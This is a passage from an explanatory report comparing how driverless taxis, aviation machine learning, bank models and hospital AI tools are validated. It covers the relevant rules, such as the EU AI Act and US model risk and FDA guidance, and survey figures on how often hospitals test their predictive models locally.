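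Overall, Waymo's taxis had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. These figures include crashes regardless of fault. The reduction in injury crashes was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48%.

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% against the local rate, but would be 66% against the Phoenix rate. Waymo advises against using a national average for this reason.

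A local baseline also depends on how completely people report crashes. Waymo raised the human injury rates to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. That estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Even without the adjustment, there would still be an overall reduction in injury crashes of about 74%.

Waymo compiled the comparison itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash counts come from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them. The figure for serious crashes is less certain than the one for injuries because it is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also sets a crash aside as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and one or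 two more serious crashes would noticeably change the figure.

The evidence is even thinner for a single new city. In Atlanta, the fleet had no serious crashes over a distance where human drivers would have had about two, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time. The injury figures are more convincing, because the fleet had about seven injury crashes where 56 would be expected.

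The total of 271.3 million miles happens to be close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. It doesn't settle the question of deaths, because their figure assumes that none occur and uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has too few miles to test for a difference in them.

The total also combines many versions of the software. In the four cities other than Atlanta, Waymo's taxis drove about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would take about 18 months to reach 275 million miles without a death. Waymo tests each new release against its own acceptance criteria before using it, so the crash record is a later check on that process.

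Deaths are too rare to provide much data, so Waymo also uses simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about human mistakes such as speeding, but reconstructing past crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

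### Entering a new city

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. A good record on those roads doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. Waymo expands in stages. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon remove the human specialists from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and carry only employees at first. In Dallas and Houston, it accepted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August.

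A new road type or vehicle also gets its own tests. Waymo planned driverless tests on Dallas freeways before carrying public passengers on them. When it began using the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put specialists back in the vehicle.

Driving in Denver will test whether these stages are long enough. According to Waymo, the cities in its data up to December 2025 had no significant snow, so neither its own crash rates nor the human ones cover snowy roads. A few successful summer months in Denver would provide no evidence about snow either, so Waymo would have to keep its cars off the road when it snows or find separate evidence that they can drive safely in it.

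Driverless cars can fail to follow traffic rules even in good weather. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis repeatedly passed school buses in Austin that had stopped to let children on or off. Every American state requires drivers to stop for such buses, though the details vary, for example on divided roads. Yet Waymo's figures for Austin up to the end of that month show 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. Crash statistics don't include illegally passing a bus unless the car hits something. A company that tested in a city only during the school holidays might encounter few school buses, so its safety case needs a specific claim about school buses and tests to support it.

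### Aircraft and the limits of their training data

Engineers usually develop aircraft software by writing requirements for what it must do, then showing that the code meets them. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that this approach doesn't suit machine learning, because the system's behaviour comes from data. For example, engineers can't write a requirement for every pattern of pixels that might be a runway.

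The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a counterpart called learning assurance, which ties the data and the tests to defined operating conditions. The developer first describes who will use the system and for what, then defines an operational domain for the whole system and a narrower operational design domain for the machine-learning part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the second domain as the conditions under which that part must work. The developer must show that its training and test data cover those conditions.

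Suppose a camera system finds the runway during landing, and its developer lists five conditions: distance, angle of approach, light, visibility and runway surface. If each has four levels, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. For each combination, the developer needs about 300 independent images without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1% of images. That is about 307,000 images for all the combinations, and a sixth condition with four levels would quadruple the number.

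This would still be far from enough to let the system land an airliner alone. The usual target for failures that would destroy the aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing would take some three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft designers therefore also rely on independent backups, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident.

Even experts find it difficult to list conditions in advance. Few would have thought to include image file format, which caused the Toronto kidney network to fail. The 2025 preprint of the aviation framework says EASA gave developers no further guidance on how to define their domains, and it proposes its own method. Without a shared method, two developers could describe the same airport approach quite differently, and the one with the vaguer description might more easily claim that its data were complete.

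EASA's rules for machine learning were still proposals at the start of 2026. Its November 2025 proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency also wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that it planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

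According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out many neural networks, however well they performed within their domain. The objection has some merit, because an investigator who can't tell why a system failed may not know which other flights are at risk.

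### A bank's own outcomes

In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which banks call SR 11-7. It covered everything from loan scores to forecasts of trading losses. It stated that the people who validate a model should generally be neither its developers nor its users, and should have no stake in the result. Validators also needed enough authority to challenge the developers, and the bank's risk-control staff needed the power to restrict a model's use.

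To validate a model, the bank examined its design and data, monitored it in use, and compared its forecasts with what happened. This comparison included back-testing, which uses outcomes from a period not used in development. The regulators stated that testing on a held-out sample was no substitute for back-testing.

Suppose a bank's model forecasts a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the model is right, the bank should expect two or three worse losses in a year of 250 trading days. Five or more would happen by chance in about 11% of years, so the bank should look more closely. Ten or more would happen by chance in only about three years in 10,000, so the bank should conclude that the model is wrong.

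A mortgage model takes much longer to test, because borrowers may default years after the decision. The regulators advised banks to add early warning measures, but not to replace the full test with them. A bank might count missed first payments, for example. The regulators also told banks to study how often staff overrode a model, since frequent overrides can mean it needs revision. When a bank adjusted a model, it was supposed to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

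The regulators applied the same principles to models bought from vendors. A bank had to validate its own use of the model, find out whether the development data resembled its situation, and monitor the results "using the bank's own outcomes". If the vendor wouldn't reveal how the model worked, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the score changed, or compare the scores with those of another model. The regulators set out this form of local validation 12 years before Youssef and colleagues proposed something similar for hospitals.

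### What American regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) presents this as a response to 15 years of experience and advances in modelling. The regulators still expect banks to validate models, monitor them and compare forecasts with outcomes, but they have relaxed their expectations in several ways.

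Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank reviews a model depends on the model. The 2011 version called for a review at least once a year. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can start earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on use. The 2011 version allowed something similar where a bank lacked data. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

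The section on models bought from vendors is also shorter, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes its expectations as streamlined. A bank should still understand a vendor's model and check whether it remains accurate and suitable, and either its own staff or outsiders can do the validation. But the section no longer includes explicit instructions to use the bank's own outcomes and to check whether the development data represent its situation. A careful bank would probably still do both, since the agencies note that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, but others could rely more heavily on the vendor's results.

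The new guidance covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applicants. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that both are new and changing rapidly, and that banks should use their existing risk management to decide what controls these systems need. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for a conventional credit score, but much less for a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision.

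The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that existing expectations apply in the meantime. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, stresses how much bankers must now work out for themselves. Both can be right, because a general duty to manage risk doesn't specify how to test a system whose possible outputs nobody can list.

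### Who decides, and how soon they learn

| | Driverless taxis, US | Aviation, EU proposals | Banking, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits of use | The company, with permit conditions in some states | The developer, subject to the regulator's approval | The bank |
| Who checks before use | Mainly the company | The regulator | The bank's validators or outside experts |
| What leads to new checks | A new city, road type, vehicle or software release | A change to the system or its domain | A material change, a new use, or results outside the bank's limits |
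| How quickly errors show | Crashes at once; injury rates in months; death rates in years | Rarely, because accidents are rare | Trading losses within a day; bad loans over years |

Aviation has the strongest reason to demand evidence before a system is used, because serious accidents are so rare that an airline could use a dangerous system for years without having one. A trading desk can rely more on monitoring, since it gets new results every day and can stop using a model before the losses grow.

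Of the three fields, driving places the most trust in the company. Waymo decides when its own cars are ready for the next stage, and it also profits from moving quickly. Federal regulators can investigate and press for a recall, but they don't approve the software before it goes on the road. The 2011 banking guidance addressed the same conflict of interest by separating validators from developers. Under the 2026 version, reviewers should still be independent enough to stay objective, but the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That could work well in a small bank with few specialists, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a review was independent.

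### Are these checks too slow and costly?

Delaying a new system can do harm if it is better than what it replaces. By Waymo's figures, its taxis have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If extra testing meant that people drove 10 million miles the taxis would otherwise have driven, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. A bank that waits a year to replace a poor credit model may turn away good borrowers in the meantime.

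The calculation assumes that the benefit is already known, which isn't true in a new city. Waymo's record also suggests that a company can enter cities in stages and still grow quickly. Its total mileage in four cities rose by 54% in the first half of 2026, and nearly 150,000 people in Dallas rode in its taxis before the service opened to everyone. Some stages may have been unnecessary or longer than needed, but they limited how many people a local fault could affect.

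Aviation can't yet give the same answer for machine learning, because airliners' very good safety record comes mostly from software with written requirements and from independent backups. The cost of the new approach is also hard to predict while developers are still working out how to define a domain.

The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the lighter rules for banks, thanking the agencies for practical updates and noting that the old guidance predated major advances in technology (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). There is a reasonable case for spending less on models that affect few decisions. The value of the yearly reviews is hard to judge because models that fail a bank's internal review rarely become public. The reviews were probably most useful for long loans, where a model can go wrong well before defaults reveal it.

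## Who is required to test locally, and do they?

In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to check the models they buy against the banks' own outcomes. Hospitals have no equally clear duty in the European Union or under US federal law. In both places, the law makes developers responsible for most of the testing, while hospitals mainly have to use the system as intended. Many American hospitals test their models anyway, but these tend to be the larger and richer ones.

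### What Europe asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest testing rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as deciding on loans and welfare benefits, and Annex I covers products with their own safety laws, including medical devices. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). A hospital that builds a system for its own wards can therefore be both provider and deployer.

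Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 10* is the rule closest to domain-specific calibration. It requires a developer's training and test data to take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", which the developer states. A company that sells a sepsis alert for all adult patients in Europe needs data covering far more kinds of hospital than one that sells it only for large surgical wards. The stated purpose works much like a driverless car's operational design domain.

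Article 10 doesn't require data from every hospital that buys the system, and a developer may combine several datasets to make them representative enough. Combining them may not help under a concept shift, because a model trained on pooled data can be wrong even at the hospitals that supplied the data.

The Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life and requires the developer to declare that level in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. A developer could truthfully declare a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 for the intensive care alert, even though only 16% of the alerts on a ward would be real.

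The Commission's *Article 72* requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale. The developer may get this data from deployers, and for many systems it will have to, because only the hospital knows which patients became ill. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the developer's monitoring plan.

### What Europe asks of deployers

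Under the Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to compare predictions with outcomes before relying on them.

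A developer could create a duty to test locally by requiring a local test in its instructions. In Aberdeen, Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia, but the screening service ran out of time and used older thresholds. An EU hospital would probably be breaking the law if it skipped recalibration that the instructions required.

A deployer that controls its input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement might have led someone to notice the wrong image format in Toronto. But a hospital could check its inputs carefully without learning whether the predictions were right.

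The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be far too short for breast screening, because missed cancers can take years to appear.

Hospitals that adjust a system themselves may take on much heavier duties. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer can become the provider, responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. One way is to make a "substantial modification", which includes a change that the developer didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets those requirements. Choosing a threshold within a range the developer had assessed should not make a hospital the provider, but refitting the weights on its own could. Developers who want their customers to calibrate locally should therefore include local calibration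 in the original assessment.

### Later dates and old systems

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies Articles 10, 15 and 26 to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems as reasons.

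A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. But a model can become less accurate without any change in its design. For example, a private hospital could keep using an alert from 2027 for years while its patients and procedures changed, and these parts of the Act might never apply to it.

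The rules for medical devices may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit duties such as those in Articles 10 and 15. Medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

Article 60 allows developers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. It originally covered only Annex III uses, and the Omnibus extended it to Annex I products such as medical devices. The developer's plan must describe the places, people and period covered by the test. The 2024 text limited a test to six months, extendable by another six. This would be long enough to measure how often the intensive care alert was right, but not how many cancers a screening system missed. Article 60 does not require developers to run such a test, and hospitals have no duty to host one.

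### What American authorisation establishes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, while the riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Each decision covers a product and its stated use, but doesn't establish that the product will work at a particular hospital.

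A manufacturer may need a new FDA review before it significantly changes an authorised device, which can slow local adjustment. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

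For a breast screening system, such a plan might allow a new threshold after a scanner update, provided the system still caught at least 85% of cancers in a sample of 200 cases from the updated scanner. After their trial in London, Kelly and colleagues wanted regulators to allow such advance agreements. The plan doesn't oblige the hospital to do anything, though, and the manufacturer would still need someone to supply the cases.

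Some software that supports medical decisions isn't a device at all. Under a 2016 law, it falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
- it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets that person review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software

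A system that reads mammograms does not meet the first condition. The intensive care alert probably does not meet the last one, because a nurse answering an urgent page has little time to examine the reasoning. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that warns of sepsis as a device.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that interprets the law more loosely than its 2022 guidance, which generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Hospitals may therefore receive more tools whose accuracy the FDA has never reviewed, which makes their own tests more important.

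FDA rules apply mainly to manufacturers and don't require a hospital to validate a product locally before using it. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule came closer. It required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them. But a hospital could do that without measuring a tool's accuracy on its own patients.

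### How many hospitals test?

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the best-known figures in *Health Affairs* in early 2025. According to Tradeoffs (2025), they found that about two-thirds of US hospitals used AI and predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% said they had tested the tools for accuracy and 44% for bias.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures, based on the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. Chang and colleagues work for the federal office responsible for health IT policy. The table shows what share of the hospitals using predictive AI reported each kind of check.

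| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, only some or a few | 17% | 11% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, only some or a few | 29% | 17% |
| Monitoring after launch, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after launch, only some or a few | not asked | 20% |

The two sets of figures differ less than they seem to. Chang and colleagues' 2023 totals, 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, include hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models. The shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year are close to Nong's 61% and 44%.

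Testing became more thorough in 2024, mostly because hospitals that already tested some models began testing more of them. Only about 3% of hospitals reported no testing for accuracy that year and about 5% reported none for bias, but 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. Those answers are worrying because the survey usually went to the chief information officer, who is supposed to know most about the hospital's software, though they may only mean that another department did the testing.

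The figures probably overstate how much testing happens at each site. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey question covered evaluation with data from the respondent's "hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent organisation had tested the model on patients elsewhere. In the nine-hospital network described earlier, the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a test result from one of those hospitals might not have held at another.

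The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports, and only 51% responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for differences in size, location and similar features, but hospitals that take testing seriously may have been more willing to answer. Readers can't tell from a yes how many patients the test included or whether a bad result would have stopped the hospital from using the model.

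### Money and dependence on vendors

Richer hospitals are more likely to have predictive AI and to test it. Chang and colleagues found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used it in 2024, compared with 37% of independent ones. Among hospitals that used it, those in systems, those in cities, and medium and large hospitals were more likely to report local tests. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports Nong's finding that testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins.

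MedTech Dive reports from the same study that 79% of hospitals with predictive models used ones from the supplier of their electronic records, while just over half used models they had built themselves. The hospitals that built their own were more likely to test locally. A team that can build a model already has the analysts, cleaned records and recorded outcomes needed to test it, so testing takes little extra work. The difference therefore doesn't show that buying a model makes a hospital careless.

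Customers of the largest records supplier were also more likely to report local tests than customers of other suppliers. The largest supplier's customers may be bigger hospitals on average, or the supplier may make testing easier. A hospital that depends on a vendor can still test a model, although it may not be able to fix the problems it finds. Michigan Medicine measured the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model but couldn't change the model's weights.

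### Should each hospital do the work?

The strongest reason to make hospitals test is that some faults exist only on site. No outside body would have found the login timeout in Aberdeen without using that service's own connection. Patients and outcomes also differ from place to place. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that a federal readmission model did poorly in Maryland and Florida without retraining. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced bias between groups of patients, but large differences between hospitals remained, so adjusting a model to a whole state may not be enough.

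Very small hospitals could find a strict duty to test locally impossible to meet. Critical access hospitals, a federal category for remote hospitals, have fewer than 25 beds. If one admits 1,000 patients a year and 2% need intensive care, it would take three years to see the 60 such patients needed for the earlier test of missed cases. Funding to hire analysts wouldn't shorten that time.

If the hospital had to test the tool locally, it might give up the tool or run a test too small to be informative. Without that requirement, it may use the tool untested. In a statement from the University of Minnesota, Nong warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients, while richer ones can design and evaluate their own.

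Going without a tool is a loss only if the tool helps. A hospital that never bought Epic's first sepsis model probably missed very little. But if later systems do improve care, a testing rule that only large hospitals can meet would keep patients at small hospitals from benefiting.

### Should developers or shared laboratories do it?

A developer knows how its model works, can correct it for every customer at once, and earns money from selling it. The developer can also pool results from all its customers. Suppose 100 clinics each see 20 patients a year with the outcome. Together they see about 167 a month, so the developer could notice within a month or so if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% everywhere. A single clinic could easily take years to notice. But if sensitivity fell to 50% at only one clinic, the pooled figure would drop from 90% to 89.6%, too small a change to notice.

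Developers also have a reason to choose tests that their products pass. Epic, for example, tested its first sepsis model against a more favourable definition of sepsis than the Michigan researchers used. The EU's monitoring rules don't remove this conflict of interest, because the developer still designs the monitoring system and analyses the results.

A shared laboratory could be more independent. It would hold records from many kinds of hospital, keep them hidden from developers, and publish how each product performed on them. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of American health systems and technology companies, has promoted such laboratories. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues similarly suggested national datasets for setting thresholds in breast screening. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* argues that government and industry need to act on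 the lack of local evaluation.

This could save a lot of time. On the earlier estimate, a reviewer needs 215 hours to read the notes of 860 patients. If 300 hospitals each did this for the same model, it would take 64,500 hours. A laboratory that reviewed 860 patients from each of 20 varied hospitals would need 4,300 hours.

However, a laboratory's result is external validation for any hospital whose records it doesn't hold. If most of the records come from large teaching hospitals, the result may be a poor guide to performance at a remote hospital with 20 beds. Companies that fund or help run a laboratory may also influence how it judges their competitors.

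A sensible arrangement would give each body the tests it can carry out. A laboratory or a group of similar hospitals could measure sensitivity and probability calibration, which require many patients with known outcomes. The developer could supply the software for local checks and correct faults that appear at several sites. Even a small hospital could then run the system silently for a few weeks, confirm that it receives the right data, and compare the number of alerts with what the laboratory found at similar hospitals. These checks would catch a broken connection or a badly wrong threshold, but not a modest fall in sensitivity.

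Somebody would still have to pay for the laboratory. If it charged every hospital the same fee, the smallest ones might again have to choose between using an untested tool and going without one.
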